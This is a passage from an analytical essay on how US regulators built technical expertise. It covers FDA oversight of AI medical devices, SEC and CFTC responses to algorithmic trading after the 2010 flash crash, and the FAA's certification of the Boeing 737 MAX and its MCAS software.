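Imagine software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. In its first application, the maker could propose to retrain the software every six months on scans from more hospitals. The plan would have to set out:

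- which parts of the software may change, and within what limits;
- how the maker will test each new version, for instance by requiring it to find at least 95 percent of the strokes in a fixed set of scans;
- what could go wrong, and how the tests and other safeguards would deal with it.

A version that fails the test, or that looks for tumours as well as strokes, falls outside the plan.

Thompson liked this idea much better than Pre-Cert and thought the FDA could do a lot of it under existing law. FDA reviewers had already accepted some plans before the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act gave the plans an explicit legal basis on December 29, 2022. The law probably made manufacturers more willing to rely on them.

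The plans also suited the FDA's expertise. A reviewer who can judge whether a stroke detector is accurate can usually judge a proposed test of its next version, but judging whether Samsung has a good engineering culture takes different skills. However, the reviewer assesses the test before the new version exists. If the fixed set includes scans from too few patients of some kind, the maker could follow the plan exactly and still release a version that works badly for those patients.

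Cybersecurity is a clearer case of the law lagging behind what the agency knew. The FDA published final guidance in 2014 on the security information that applications should contain, but the guidance was not binding. The 2022 act let the agency require security plans for devices that hackers might reach, according to Mintz's *FDA's Digital Health High Notes from 2022*.

### The Digital Health Center of Excellence

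The FDA created the Digital Health Center of Excellence within its device center in 2020. FDA's *Digital Health Center of Excellence* lists sharing specialist knowledge, building partnerships and developing new ways to regulate among its aims. The digital health center works on policy for the whole field, while the device center's review offices handle individual applications.

Its leadership has changed often. Bakul Patel, the first director, had led the FDA's digital health work during Pre-Cert and left for Google in 2022, the year the pilot ended. Google already owned Fitbit, and its parent company owned Verily; both were among the pilot's nine participants. Critics of the revolving door worry about such moves, but there is no evidence that this one affected the pilot. All the participants' applications went through the normal review, whatever the test results.

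Brendan O'Leary served as acting director until January 2023, when the FDA appointed Troy Tazbaz, a former senior vice president at the software company Oracle. Tazbaz knew the software industry but was new to the agency, and he left in early 2025. The center had three leaders in about three years while it was writing the first guidance on change control plans.

The FDA also recruited one of its critics, Fu, who had urged the agency in 2011 to make more use of outside software experts. In 2021 he took a post in its device center, working on the security of medical devices (University of Michigan's *U-Michigan professor appointed to FDA medical device security post* (2021)).

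### Staff losses since 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed hundreds of probationary FDA employees, including reviewers in the device center. About a week later the agency asked many of the device reviewers to come back. In March the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 more FDA jobs. It said the cuts would not affect device reviewers, but reviewers also rely on colleagues who run their computer systems, write policy and organise meetings with companies.

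Most employees on probation are new to their jobs, so dismissing them tends to remove the staff with the most recent knowledge of industry. Rehiring can restore staff numbers within days, but people with good prospects in industry may not return, and those who do have a reason to keep looking for other work.

The center was still making policy in 2026, when the FDA published its discussion paper on generative AI devices. Only part of what the agency's pump engineers learned applies to these devices. Static analysis can find a buffer overflow because the error is in the program's instructions. But a generative model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set during training, so searching the code cannot show whether the model will give a patient bad advice.

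## Did quantitative analysts improve the SEC's rules on algorithmic trading?

In 2010 the SEC could not see most of the orders that computers sent to the stock exchanges it regulated, whereas the FDA's engineers could search a pump's software for errors. After a crash that May, the SEC recruited people who could analyse trading data and bought a system that supplied much more of it. The recruits greatly cut the time the agency needs to work out what happened in a market, and their findings are consistent with the details of two rules, on price limits and on small trades. But the SEC proposed most of its new trading rules before it had the system, and crashes and computer failures explain those rules better than research does.

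### Why speed pays

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides when to trade, at what price or in what quantity. A mutual fund that wants to sell a million shares might use one to split the sale into thousands of small orders, so it doesn't push the price down. High-frequency trading is a faster kind, in which programs cancel many of their orders and usually hold what they buy only briefly. It made up about half of US share trading by the end of 2012, according to *Computerized Trading Venues* (2013), the record of a Senate Banking Committee hearing.

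Shares then traded on 13 exchanges and nearly 40 alternative systems, including "dark pools", which do not display their orders. More than 200 brokers also filled customers' orders in-house. A fast trader can profit when a share's price briefly differs between two of these places, or when the prices of related products are briefly inconsistent. Berman (2011), in *Market Structure*, gives the example of an exchange-traded fund, which holds a basket of shares and itself trades like a share. When a share in the basket changes price, the fund's price should change too, and the first program to detect a gap can buy whichever is cheaper, the fund or the basket, and sell the other. Investors who save for retirement through such funds benefit because they pay a fair price.

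The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* describes the dispute over whether high-frequency trading is good for other investors. Supporters say it makes shares easier to trade and narrows the gap between buying and selling prices. Critics object that firms can gain an advantage by paying for faster data and for space beside an exchange's computers.

### What happened on May 6, 2010

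By 2:30 that afternoon, worries about European debt had pushed the S&P 500 index down 3 percent. Two minutes later, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. According to the joint report by SEC and CFTC staff, quoted by TraderPlanet, the company's algorithm was set to sell at a rate of 9 percent of trading volume. Such an algorithm sells faster when others trade more, even if the price is collapsing.

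Berman, who led the SEC's examination of the crash, describes two successive shortages of buyers:

1. The large order interacted with other algorithms and used up nearly all the offers to buy E-minis. The price fell a further 5 percent in about five minutes, until the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds.
2. Traders who profit from price differences bought the falling E-mini and sold shares and funds, which spread the fall to the stock market.
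3. Prices moved so fast that market makers' systems shut themselves off. Their owners could not tell whether the data were wrong or the danger was real.
4. Market makers withdrew from more than 300 securities, mostly exchange-traded funds, but orders to sell kept arriving.

With so few buyers left, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 percent away from their earlier levels. Shares of Accenture, a large consulting firm, fell from $40 to a penny within seconds (Korsmo 2014, *High-Frequency Trading*). Most prices recovered by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

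In *Computerized Trading*, Lauer (2012) told senators how this looked from the floor of a high-frequency firm. His firm withdrew its orders because it didn't understand what was happening, didn't trust its data and had no duty to stay in the market. He thought anyone who played down the role of such firms either had not been on a trading floor that day or had an interest in avoiding regulation. Lauer had interests too, since he was advising a group that campaigns for stronger financial rules and a company building a rival trading venue. But his account of why firms withdrew closely matches the SEC's.

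Regulators published preliminary findings on May 18 and final ones on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) noted that the preliminary report already drew on data about 19 billion traded shares and on the best prices for more than 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day. But the SEC's usual source, the public record of trades known as the consolidated tape, showed only completed trades and the best available prices. It left out the other orders waiting behind those prices, which staff needed because they determine how far a large sale will push the price.

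The staff had to find those data, combine them and rebuild the sequence of events before they could analyse it. Charles Collver, an SEC economist quoted in *SEC Has MIDAS Touch* (Flanagan, 2014), said this took many weeks and involved dozens of analysts, economists, lawyers and consultants.

### A physicist, an office and a data system

Berman had a doctorate in physics, had been a founding partner of the risk-analysis firm RiskMetrics and had helped manage a hedge fund. In 2012 the SEC chose him to head a new Office of Analytics and Research. WatersTechnology's *SEC Lines Up Analytics Firepower with Berman Hire* reports that the office was also trying to recruit Wall Street analysts for one or two years at a time.

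Berman thought regulators needed to understand causes before they changed the rules, and that economists' standard statistical tools often could not reveal those causes. He joked that the best way to understand high-frequency traders might be to become one. That would have been illegal, so the SEC bought the kind of system those traders used.

The system, called MIDAS (Market Information Data Analytics System), went live in 2013. According to the SEC's *MIDAS* (2024), it collects about a billion records a day from the exchanges, timed to the microsecond. The records include displayed orders at every price, their changes and cancellations, and the resulting trades. MIDAS also collects trades made away from the exchanges. Collver said that assembling data after an event like the 2010 crash would now take a few days at most.

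But MIDAS does not record who placed an order. Suppose a thousand orders to buy a share appear and vanish within a tenth of a second. Staff can see each order, but they can't tell whether one firm sent them all, perhaps to mislead other traders, or fifty firms reacted to the same news. They also can't follow an order through a dark pool or see the route it took to an exchange. *Dear SEC* (2013), a critical letter also posted on Themis Trading's blog, warned the agency not to draw conclusions about high-speed trading from exchange data alone, since the same firms were active in dark pools. Berman accepted that the data were incomplete.

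Staff with more data do not automatically know where to look. Berman pointed out in FinTech Futures' *SEC hopes for Midas touch from HFT surveillance system* that even if only 0.1 percent of a billion records look unusual, that leaves a million to explain. He wanted to use MIDAS to study how markets work rather than to watch them in real time.

### Buying from a firm the SEC regulates

The SEC bought MIDAS from Tradeworx, a 45-employee New Jersey company that ran its own high-frequency trading business. The newspaper article *To Regulate Rapid Traders, S.E.C. Turns to One of Them* (2012) reported a first-year cost of $2.5 million. It quoted Lauer, who compared the arrangement to "the fox guarding the hen house" and objected to letting the subject of a study build the instrument used to study it.

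The SEC replied that it had sought other bids, and that building its own database would have taken several years and cost millions of dollars more. Berman said the agency was relying on Tradeworx only for data feeds that were the same from any provider. Tradeworx's chief executive, Manoj Narang, argued that false data would be obvious, and that only high-speed trading firms had the capabilities the SEC needed. The TRADE reported that Tradeworx would not be able to see how the agency used the system.

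The SEC could check for falsified data by comparing a suspicious record with the exchange's own, but this does less to address the worry about Tradeworx's influence. The TRADE reported that the SEC was also getting analytical tools that Tradeworx used, and the firm sent experts to Washington to teach staff how to use the program. Regulators who learn how to study a market from a trading firm may also come to focus on the questions that interest that firm.

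Tradeworx also had opinions about the rules, and *Meeting with Representatives of Tradeworx, Inc* (Klima, 2013) records that Narang met an SEC commissioner in October 2013 to discuss two of them. The contract did not create this access, since Tradeworx had already sent the SEC a comment letter in April 2010 and Narang (2010) had testified before the Senate. There is no evidence that the firm slanted the SEC's research.

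### Which rules came from the analysis?

| Rule | What it does | Proposed | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access rule | Makes brokers check orders before they reach an exchange, for instance against a credit limit | January 2010 | November 2010 |
| Single-stock circuit breakers | Paused trading for five minutes after a 10 percent price move | May 2010 | June 2010 |
| Consolidated audit trail | Records every order from start to finish, and who was responsible for it | May 2010 | July 2012 |
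| Limit up-limit down | Blocks trades outside a moving range of prices | April 2011 | May 2012 |
| Regulation SCI | Makes exchanges and other important trading systems test their technology and report failures | March 2013 | November 2014 |
| Odd-lot changes | Add small orders to public price data | February 2020 | December 2020 |

The SEC proposed the market access rule almost four months before the crash, because some brokers were letting customers send orders directly to exchanges without checking them first. The rule was in force in August 2012, when a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC had identified the danger correctly, but Knight's controls were still inadequate. The agency fined the firm under the rule the following year.

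The crash prompted the first circuit breakers, which the SEC approved within five weeks. When the final staff report came out that autumn, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro said it "reaffirms the importance" of steps the agency had already taken, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Schapiro, Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report* (2010). The report contained no specific policy recommendations (CNNMoney, 2010). An advisory committee issued some in February 2011.

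The rule that replaced the circuit breakers is the best evidence that the analysts helped. From June 2010 through May 2011, sharp price moves triggered the breakers 43 times. Exchanges also reviewed 61 price spikes that had not triggered them. Berman found that 17 of these events, which many commentators called "mini flash crashes", coincided with news about the company. He thought that many others came from mistakes such as a mistyped price, and that market makers had generally stayed in the market, unlike on May 6.

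That distinction matters because stopping all trading for five minutes is an excessive response to a typing error. Suppose a share has been trading at $30 and someone enters an order to sell at $3. Under limit up-limit down, a large company's shares typically can't trade more than 5 percent away from their recent average, so no sale can take place below $28.50. If buyers absorb the order within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange pauses trading because there may be a real problem.

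Berman quoted the published proposal, which separates erroneous trades and "momentary gaps in liquidity" from more fundamental price moves. The text therefore reflects the staff's diagnosis, but it is less certain that his analysis produced that text. The exchanges filed their plan in April 2011, before his year of data was complete, and he was describing his own agency's work. He also had to infer mistakes from the pattern of trades because he could not see who had placed the orders.

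The audit trail was meant to fill that gap. The SEC proposed it 20 days after the crash, while staff were still struggling to reconstruct events, so their difficulties probably strengthened the case for it more than any finding did. Public comments led to the biggest change in the rule's text. The SEC had wanted firms to report orders in real time, but after firms objected to the cost, it let them report by the next morning. The TRADE expected the system to be running in 2014, but brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020.

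Regulation SCI followed a series of computer failures. In 2012 the exchange operator BATS failed to launch its shares on its own exchange, Nasdaq mishandled Facebook's first day of trading, and Knight nearly collapsed. The SEC held a meeting of technology specialists that October and proposed the rule five months later. MIDAS had barely started and would have been little help, since it records orders on an exchange, not faults in the exchange's software. The final rule did not cover ordinary brokers like Knight.

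MIDAS was more useful for odd lots, which are traditionally orders for fewer than 100 shares. A hundred shares at $1,000 each cost $100,000, so many investors in companies with high share prices trade in odd lots. The consolidated tape used to omit these trades, and official best prices excluded odd-lot orders even when those orders offered a better price. Odd lots were among the first subjects Berman's office studied, and the SEC began to publish figures on the trades missing from the tape, according to Markets Media's *Tradeworx Talks Market Structure*.

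Exchanges added odd-lot trades to the tape in December 2013, though academics had already pointed out that they were missing. In 2020 the SEC went further by adding some odd-lot orders to public data and reducing the standard 100-share unit for expensive shares. It supported the change with figures on how often odd lots offered better prices. The rule closely matched what staff could measure, but it came seven years after MIDAS.

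### Analysis as a reason to wait

Research can also persuade an agency not to write a rule. In April 2014, soon after Michael Lewis, in his bestseller *Flash Boys*, accused high-speed traders of rigging the market, Berman gave a speech about who was making it faster and more complex. Treasury & Risk's *Money Managers Also Drive High Speed Trading* (2014) reports the SEC's finding that ordinary money managers also used sophisticated programs to spread their orders across private venues. A rule aimed only at high-frequency firms would therefore have addressed only part of the cause.

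*Dear SEC* had predicted that the agency's research would find that the market was basically sound and that the public needed education. The critics had some reason for suspicion. Berman told an industry audience in 2013 that high-frequency trading was not the underlying cause of the crash, but MIDAS could not have established that, because it doesn't identify high-frequency traders. The CFTC's economists, whose records did identify them, had already reached the same conclusion, but they said that fast traders added to the volatility.

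Five years after the crash, the SEC had fixed many specific problems but changed little about the basic design of the market. In *Optimizing Our Equity Market Structure*, the SEC's chair acknowledged that many of the "core critical questions" still needed a full assessment.

### The CFTC asks for source code

The CFTC tried to regulate trading algorithms more directly. In 2013 it asked the industry more than 120 questions about automated trading, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. Two years later it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have made some trading firms register with the agency, required specific safeguards at three stages of an order's life, and let the CFTC demand a firm's source code without a subpoena.

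According to the withdrawal notice in the Federal Register (2020), the CFTC received 54 comment letters, held a public meeting and then received 19 more letters, all of which expressed concern. Many firms regard their code as their most valuable secret. In November 2016 the agency reduced the three stages to two and revised the source-code provisions, but commenters still called the rules too prescriptive. In June 2020 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to withdraw the proposal and rejected access to code without a subpoena.

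The CFTC's replacement for Reg AT required exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, but let them choose reasonable methods. *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020), from the futures industry trade association FIA, said the proposal drew on extensive discussions with FIA members. The CFTC adopted the principles in December 2020.

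CFTC Chairman Heath Tarbert made a strong argument that Regulation AT would have frozen a list of safeguards drawn up in 2015 while trading volumes and computing power kept growing. He also argued that exchanges understood the risks better than the regulator did. That is a reason to give exchanges flexibility, but also a reason for the CFTC to learn more, since it must still decide whether an exchange's methods are reasonable. Exchanges want their markets to work, but they also earn money from trading volume, including that of the fastest firms.

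Tarbert used the CFTC's own research to argue that electronic trading had reduced costs, citing a working paper by agency economists on the closure of the livestock trading pits. But evidence that a technology lowers everyday costs is little help in judging which safeguards will stop a rare failure.

Source code probably would not have helped the CFTC much. FDA analysts had spent 210 hours on the software of a single device, and trading firms can change their programs far more often than a pump maker does. Lauer also told the Senate that nobody understood what happened when these algorithms interacted, and regulators could not learn that from any single firm's code. The SEC met less resistance over MIDAS partly because it was buying data that exchanges already sold to traders, rather than asking firms for their secrets.

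### Economists, deadlines and departures

Berman's office belonged to the Division of Trading and Markets, which drafts the rules for exchanges and brokers. Most of the SEC's economists work in a separate Division of Economic and Risk Analysis. The SEC's Office of Inspector General concluded in *DERA Staff Research and Publications Support the SEC’s Mission* (2021, report number 567) that their research was useful to the agency. It also found that the SEC could improve its controls on that research and its communication and coordination across the agency, and made four recommendations.

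By the following year, the speed of rulemaking had become a bigger concern. The SEC had sharply increased the number of rules it proposed, and some managers told the inspector general that this could leave staff less time for research. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Watchdog Out Two Months After Criticizing Its Rulemaking* reports that managers were also relying on temporarily reassigned staff, some of whom had little or no experience writing rules.

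The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Observations on the SEC’s Rulemaking Process* (2025) examined 24 rules from 2018 through 2022 and surveyed 647 managers and staff. The divisions that wrote the rules consistently consulted economists and lawyers, as internal guidance required, but did not always involve other offices with relevant expertise. Every rule in the sample had an economic analysis, though some staff said they lacked the data or time to do this analysis well. The SEC had no agency-wide assessment of its rule-writers' skills until December 2024.

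Many of those people soon left. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) found that about 18 percent of the SEC's employees left in the financial year ending in September 2025, mostly through voluntary incentives. The Trading and Markets division lost 22 percent of its staff, and the Economic and Risk Analysis division lost 12 percent. Of the 61 employees GAO interviewed, who were not a representative sample, 33 said that departing colleagues had unique knowledge or specialist expertise.

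The SEC Office of Inspector General (2026) noted that the SEC also had a new chairman, a new regulatory agenda and new procedures for making rules. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew 14 proposals from the previous chairman's term. One of them would have extended Regulation SCI to the largest brokers, more than a decade after Knight's failure helped prompt the original rule.

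## Why did the FAA's review miss the danger in the 737 MAX?

Boeing employees did most of the checking of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. Some of them noticed weaknesses in the aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, before the FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, and they raised these concerns inside Boeing. The FAA engineers responsible for approving the design did not fully understand the software until after the first of two crashes, which together killed 346 people.

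The evidence on MCAS suggests that the FAA's review missed the danger mainly because existing knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. The agency was also short of specialists, and its managers sometimes overruled the ones it had.

### A new aircraft on a 1967 design

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate, for which the manufacturer must show that the design complies with the regulations and the FAA must find that it does. A manufacturer that changes an approved design can apply for an amended certificate instead of a new one. Under the Changed Product Rule, it must show that the changed parts, and any parts the changes affect, meet current standards. The rest can usually stay as it was. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth aircraft derived from it.

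After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the rule left a gap. The MAX had the same angle-of-attack sensors as the previous 737, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. Nobody had to reassess the sensors because Boeing hadn't changed them and its changes to the plane didn't affect them, but MCAS now depended on them. The team recommended that reviewers also examine unchanged parts that affect a change.

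The rule allows exceptions where meeting a current standard would be impractical. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how Boeing obtained one for cockpit alerts. Most modern airliners have a system that helps pilots decide which of several faults to deal with first. In 2012 Boeing employees recognised that the 737's older alerts would not meet the current regulation. They planned to argue that a new system would cost too much for the safety it added, and wanted the finance staff's help with "how to structure our cost story". A new system would also have required more pilot training. The FAA accepted the argument. Pilots in both crashes faced several alerts at once, and some experts think the modern system might have reduced their confusion.

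Experts disagree about whether an application for an entirely new certificate would have made the aircraft safer. A special committee set up by the transport secretary asked a range of experts, who consistently said it would not. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", partly because a new aircraft would have needed modern alerts. The engineer has a good point about the alerts, but a new application would not by itself have revealed to the FAA changes that Boeing made to MCAS four years later.

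### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years. In 2005 it created a programme that gives this authority to whole organisations. About 1,500 people belonged to Boeing's delegated unit, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The FAA office that oversaw the unit had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme.

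The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA first kept the safety documents related to MCAS but later delegated those too.

The FAA did some of the review itself. ATW's *FAA details Boeing 737 MAX MCAS oversight handover* reports that Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told senators the agency had been "directly involved in the System Safety Review" of MCAS. FAA engineers and pilots also took part in 133 of the 297 certification test flights. The joint review team accepted that extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator stays sufficiently involved, but concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's plans for checking the system were adequate.

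### How MCAS worked

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, and they made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, compensated for this automatically:

1. A sensor on one side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
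3. The pilots could reverse the movement with electric switches.
4. If the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could push the nose down again.

The surgical robot in the FDA's example compares two sets of sensors and halts if they disagree. The MAX also had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and could not detect a false reading. A separate alert should have told pilots when the sensors disagreed. More than 80 percent of the aircraft lacked a working alert, according to a 2022 letter from DeFazio and Larsen, the two congressmen who led the House investigation.

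Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. During flight tests in 2016, it found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed near a stall, when the wing loses lift. Boeing extended MCAS to these conditions and made it stronger. The maximum stabilizer movement per activation rose from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5, according to AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*.

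Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within four seconds. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that this assumption let the company give MCAS a less critical safety rating and avoid more complex assessments. At MCAS's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, the stabilizer would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

before the pilots acted, which Boeing thought they could easily correct. A pilot who took nine seconds would face a movement of about 2.4 degrees. Boeing had reason to worry about slower reactions. In 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Boeing also reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, since the crew would rebalance the aircraft each time.

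On October 28, 2018, a newly installed sensor gave false readings that set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew cut the electric power to the stabilizer. The captain later reported other warnings but did not mention cutting the power. The next day, a different crew struggled against more than 20 MCAS activations before the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

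### Who knew about each change

House investigators reconstructed much of what Boeing's employees knew, and the transport department's inspector general did the same for FAA staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) summarises a finding that people involved in the FAA's flight tests knew Boeing had changed MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certification did not.

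| Date | Event | Who knew | Who apparently did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS | Boeing staff, including four delegates | The FAA |
| June 2013 | Boeing employees plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system | Boeing staff, including a delegate who agreed | The FAA |
| March 2016 | Boeing managers approve the stronger, low-speed version | Boeing staff | The FAA officials who agreed, hours later, to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
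| 2016 | A delegate raises concerns about false sensor data and repeated activation | Boeing staff | The FAA |
| Summer 2016 | FAA pilots fly the MAX with the stronger version | FAA flight-test staff | FAA certification engineers |

The 2013 plan is the clearest evidence that Boeing employees wanted to limit scrutiny. They warned in meeting notes that if they emphasised MCAS as new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". It is less clear that Boeing timed its request about the manual to hide the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the request with the redesign.

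The documents would not have given an FAA engineer a complete picture either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found problems with several of them:

- The hazard assessment reached the FAA as a summary, too late to influence the design. Important assumptions were in Boeing's internal papers.
- The system safety assessment covered a version of the software that worked only at high speed. Boeing revised the software twice more before the FAA approved the aircraft, but did not update the assessment.
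- An analysis of combined failures stayed inside Boeing. It considered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other, but did not separately examine a false reading from one sensor.
- The draft pilots' manual no longer described MCAS, so the FAA board that decides how much training pilots need could not judge it properly.

Boeing mentioned the low-speed change in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its significance, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021), a newspaper account of the inspector general's main report. Someone at such a briefing could easily have missed the danger, because seeing it required knowing that MCAS now worked at low speed, that it was four times as powerful, and that one faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. Different groups at the FAA held different parts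 of this information.

The FAA began asking detailed questions in January 2019. Its staff then drafted a report concluding that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood MCAS from Boeing's safety assessment. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

### Three different failures

A regulator can miss a danger because it has no suitable expert, because its expert lacks the information, or because a manager overrules the expert. All three happened at the FAA, but the evidence connecting them to MCAS varies.

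The FAA was short of experts. Some of the 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office were new and had little certification experience, and the same people had to approve designs and audit Boeing's delegates. The joint review team also found very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, in the FAA's certification service, and nobody designed a human-factors test for MCAS.

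Such a specialist might well have questioned the four-second assumption, which allows one second for a pilot to recognise a problem and three to react. It comes from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The three-second figure dates from the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot more closely. The review team found no studies that supported the FAA's figures, while a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event. The FAA had not used the available research to update its guidance.

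The lack of information probably mattered more. The review team believed that if FAA technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would likely have demanded a formal analysis of it, which would likely have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The team was judging in hindsight, but its conclusion is believable because Boeing's delegates had already asked some of the right questions. In 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

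The delegates did not tell the FAA, in some cases because no rule required them to. Under Boeing's procedures, they were also supposed to try to resolve problems within the company first, and to give their unit a summary of any technical conversation with an FAA engineer. In Boeing's November 2016 survey, 39 percent of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey did not measure how many decisions the pressure changed. But the inspector general found documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed delegates to approve work without enough time to review it, and concluded that the unit was not independent enough.

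The FAA had known about the conflict of interest for some time. In a 2015 settlement, it required the two most senior people in Boeing's delegated unit to stop advocating for the company.

The House committee's report gives two examples of FAA managers who overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. In one, specialists feared that fragments from a damaged engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. The other concerned lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787 Dreamliner. Neither decision involved MCAS, and the committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, had a political interest in stronger regulation. But a survey commissioned by the FAA supports their concern. In it, 56 percent of certification service employees said that outsiders had too much influence on the agency and that this affected safety.

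Managers at Boeing also overruled experts. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding a computer-based estimate of airspeed to check against the measured speed, as on the 787. Managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training for pilots. The Senate Commerce Committee later collected accounts from whistleblowers who said Boeing had ignored specialists' warnings about both the 787 and the 737 MAX. To the extent that the FAA depended on Boeing's documents, it would mostly have seen the designs Boeing settled on, without learning that specialists had objected.

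### A rule on pilot error that took 17 years

The FAA had known for more than two decades that pilots could misunderstand cockpit automation. In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew pushed the nose down while the autopilot moved the stabilizer to bring it up. The FAA formed a team of specialists from the US and Europe. *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, the team's 1996 report, found that pilots often did not understand what automated systems were doing or why. It recommended that regulators evaluate new designs for the errors pilots were likely to make, and also identified gaps in regulators' own knowledge of human performance.

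In May 2013, the FAA adopted a rule that requires manufacturers to show that trained crews can safely use each piece of cockpit equipment by itself and in combination with the others, and that the design helps crews manage errors as far as practicable.

The rule took so long partly because the problem was difficult. An engineer can test whether a switch works, but it's harder to specify how confusing a cockpit is allowed to be. In 1999 the FAA asked a working group of regulators and industry experts to develop a proposal, and the group took until 2004. European regulators adopted a similar rule in 2007. The FAA did not publish its own proposal until 2011, so lack of technical knowledge can't explain the last few years. More likely, the rule competed with other rules for staff and attention. A US agency also has to estimate a major rule's benefits, and it's hard to estimate how many accidents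 a less confusing cockpit would prevent.

Another safety rule took even longer. By 2001, an advisory group had recommended new standards for assessing complex aircraft systems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review complained in 2019 that the FAA still hadn't adopted them, and that manufacturers could therefore rely on "geriatric guidance". The FAA issued the rule in 2024.

The official record of the MAX's certification lists the 2013 rule without any exceptions, although Boeing applied before the rule was issued. Manufacturers normally have to meet the standards in force when they apply, but Boeing chose to comply with some later ones. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020) dates Boeing's initial application to January 2012, while the joint review dates it to June 30.

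Boeing and the FAA applied the rule to only part of the aircraft. They could not have applied it fully because it depends on the standard for cockpit alerts, from which Boeing had an exception. Boeing also did not identify MCAS as covered by the rule, so nobody assessed MCAS against it. This may be because the rule concerns equipment intended for the crew's use, and MCAS was supposed to work without the pilots' involvement. But the pilots were also Boeing's main safeguard if MCAS failed.

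### Downer's case for judging people

Downer's argument about bird-strike tests also applies here. If the people who build an aircraft hold most of the tacit knowledge needed to judge it, the FAA has reasons to delegate besides saving money. It cannot fully judge the aircraft, so it has to judge whether the builders are competent and honest.

If Downer is right, hiring more FAA engineers would help only up to a point. An FAA engineer who worked full-time on the MAX would still know it less well than its designers did. The agency would most need expertise in choosing delegates, staying in contact with them and noticing when their employer pressured them.

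The FAA had weakened its ability to do this. It used to appoint individual engineers as its representatives, but the 2005 programme let an approved company choose the members of its own unit. The FAA could hardly get to know them all. Boeing's unit outnumbered the FAA office that oversaw it by about 33 to 1. Downer gives a ratio of 11 to 1 for 1992, though the two figures count somewhat different groups. Boeing's communication procedures made personal contact even harder.

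But the MCAS case also shows a limit to Downer's argument. Even without years of experience with the MAX, an FAA engineer with an accurate two-page description of the final software could have asked what would happen if the only sensor in use failed. The delegates did ask this, so their technical judgement was often good. The FAA had assessed its delegates' competence but had not made sure that they could safely report problems to it.

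### The 2020 reform law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It addressed several of these problems:

- The FAA must approve the individual members of a company's delegated unit and give them advisers at the agency whom they can contact.
- Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot.
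- Before it delegates work on critical design features, the FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.
- Manufacturers face larger penalties for putting undue pressure on delegates. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that the FAA pointed to this new power after Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included such allegations.

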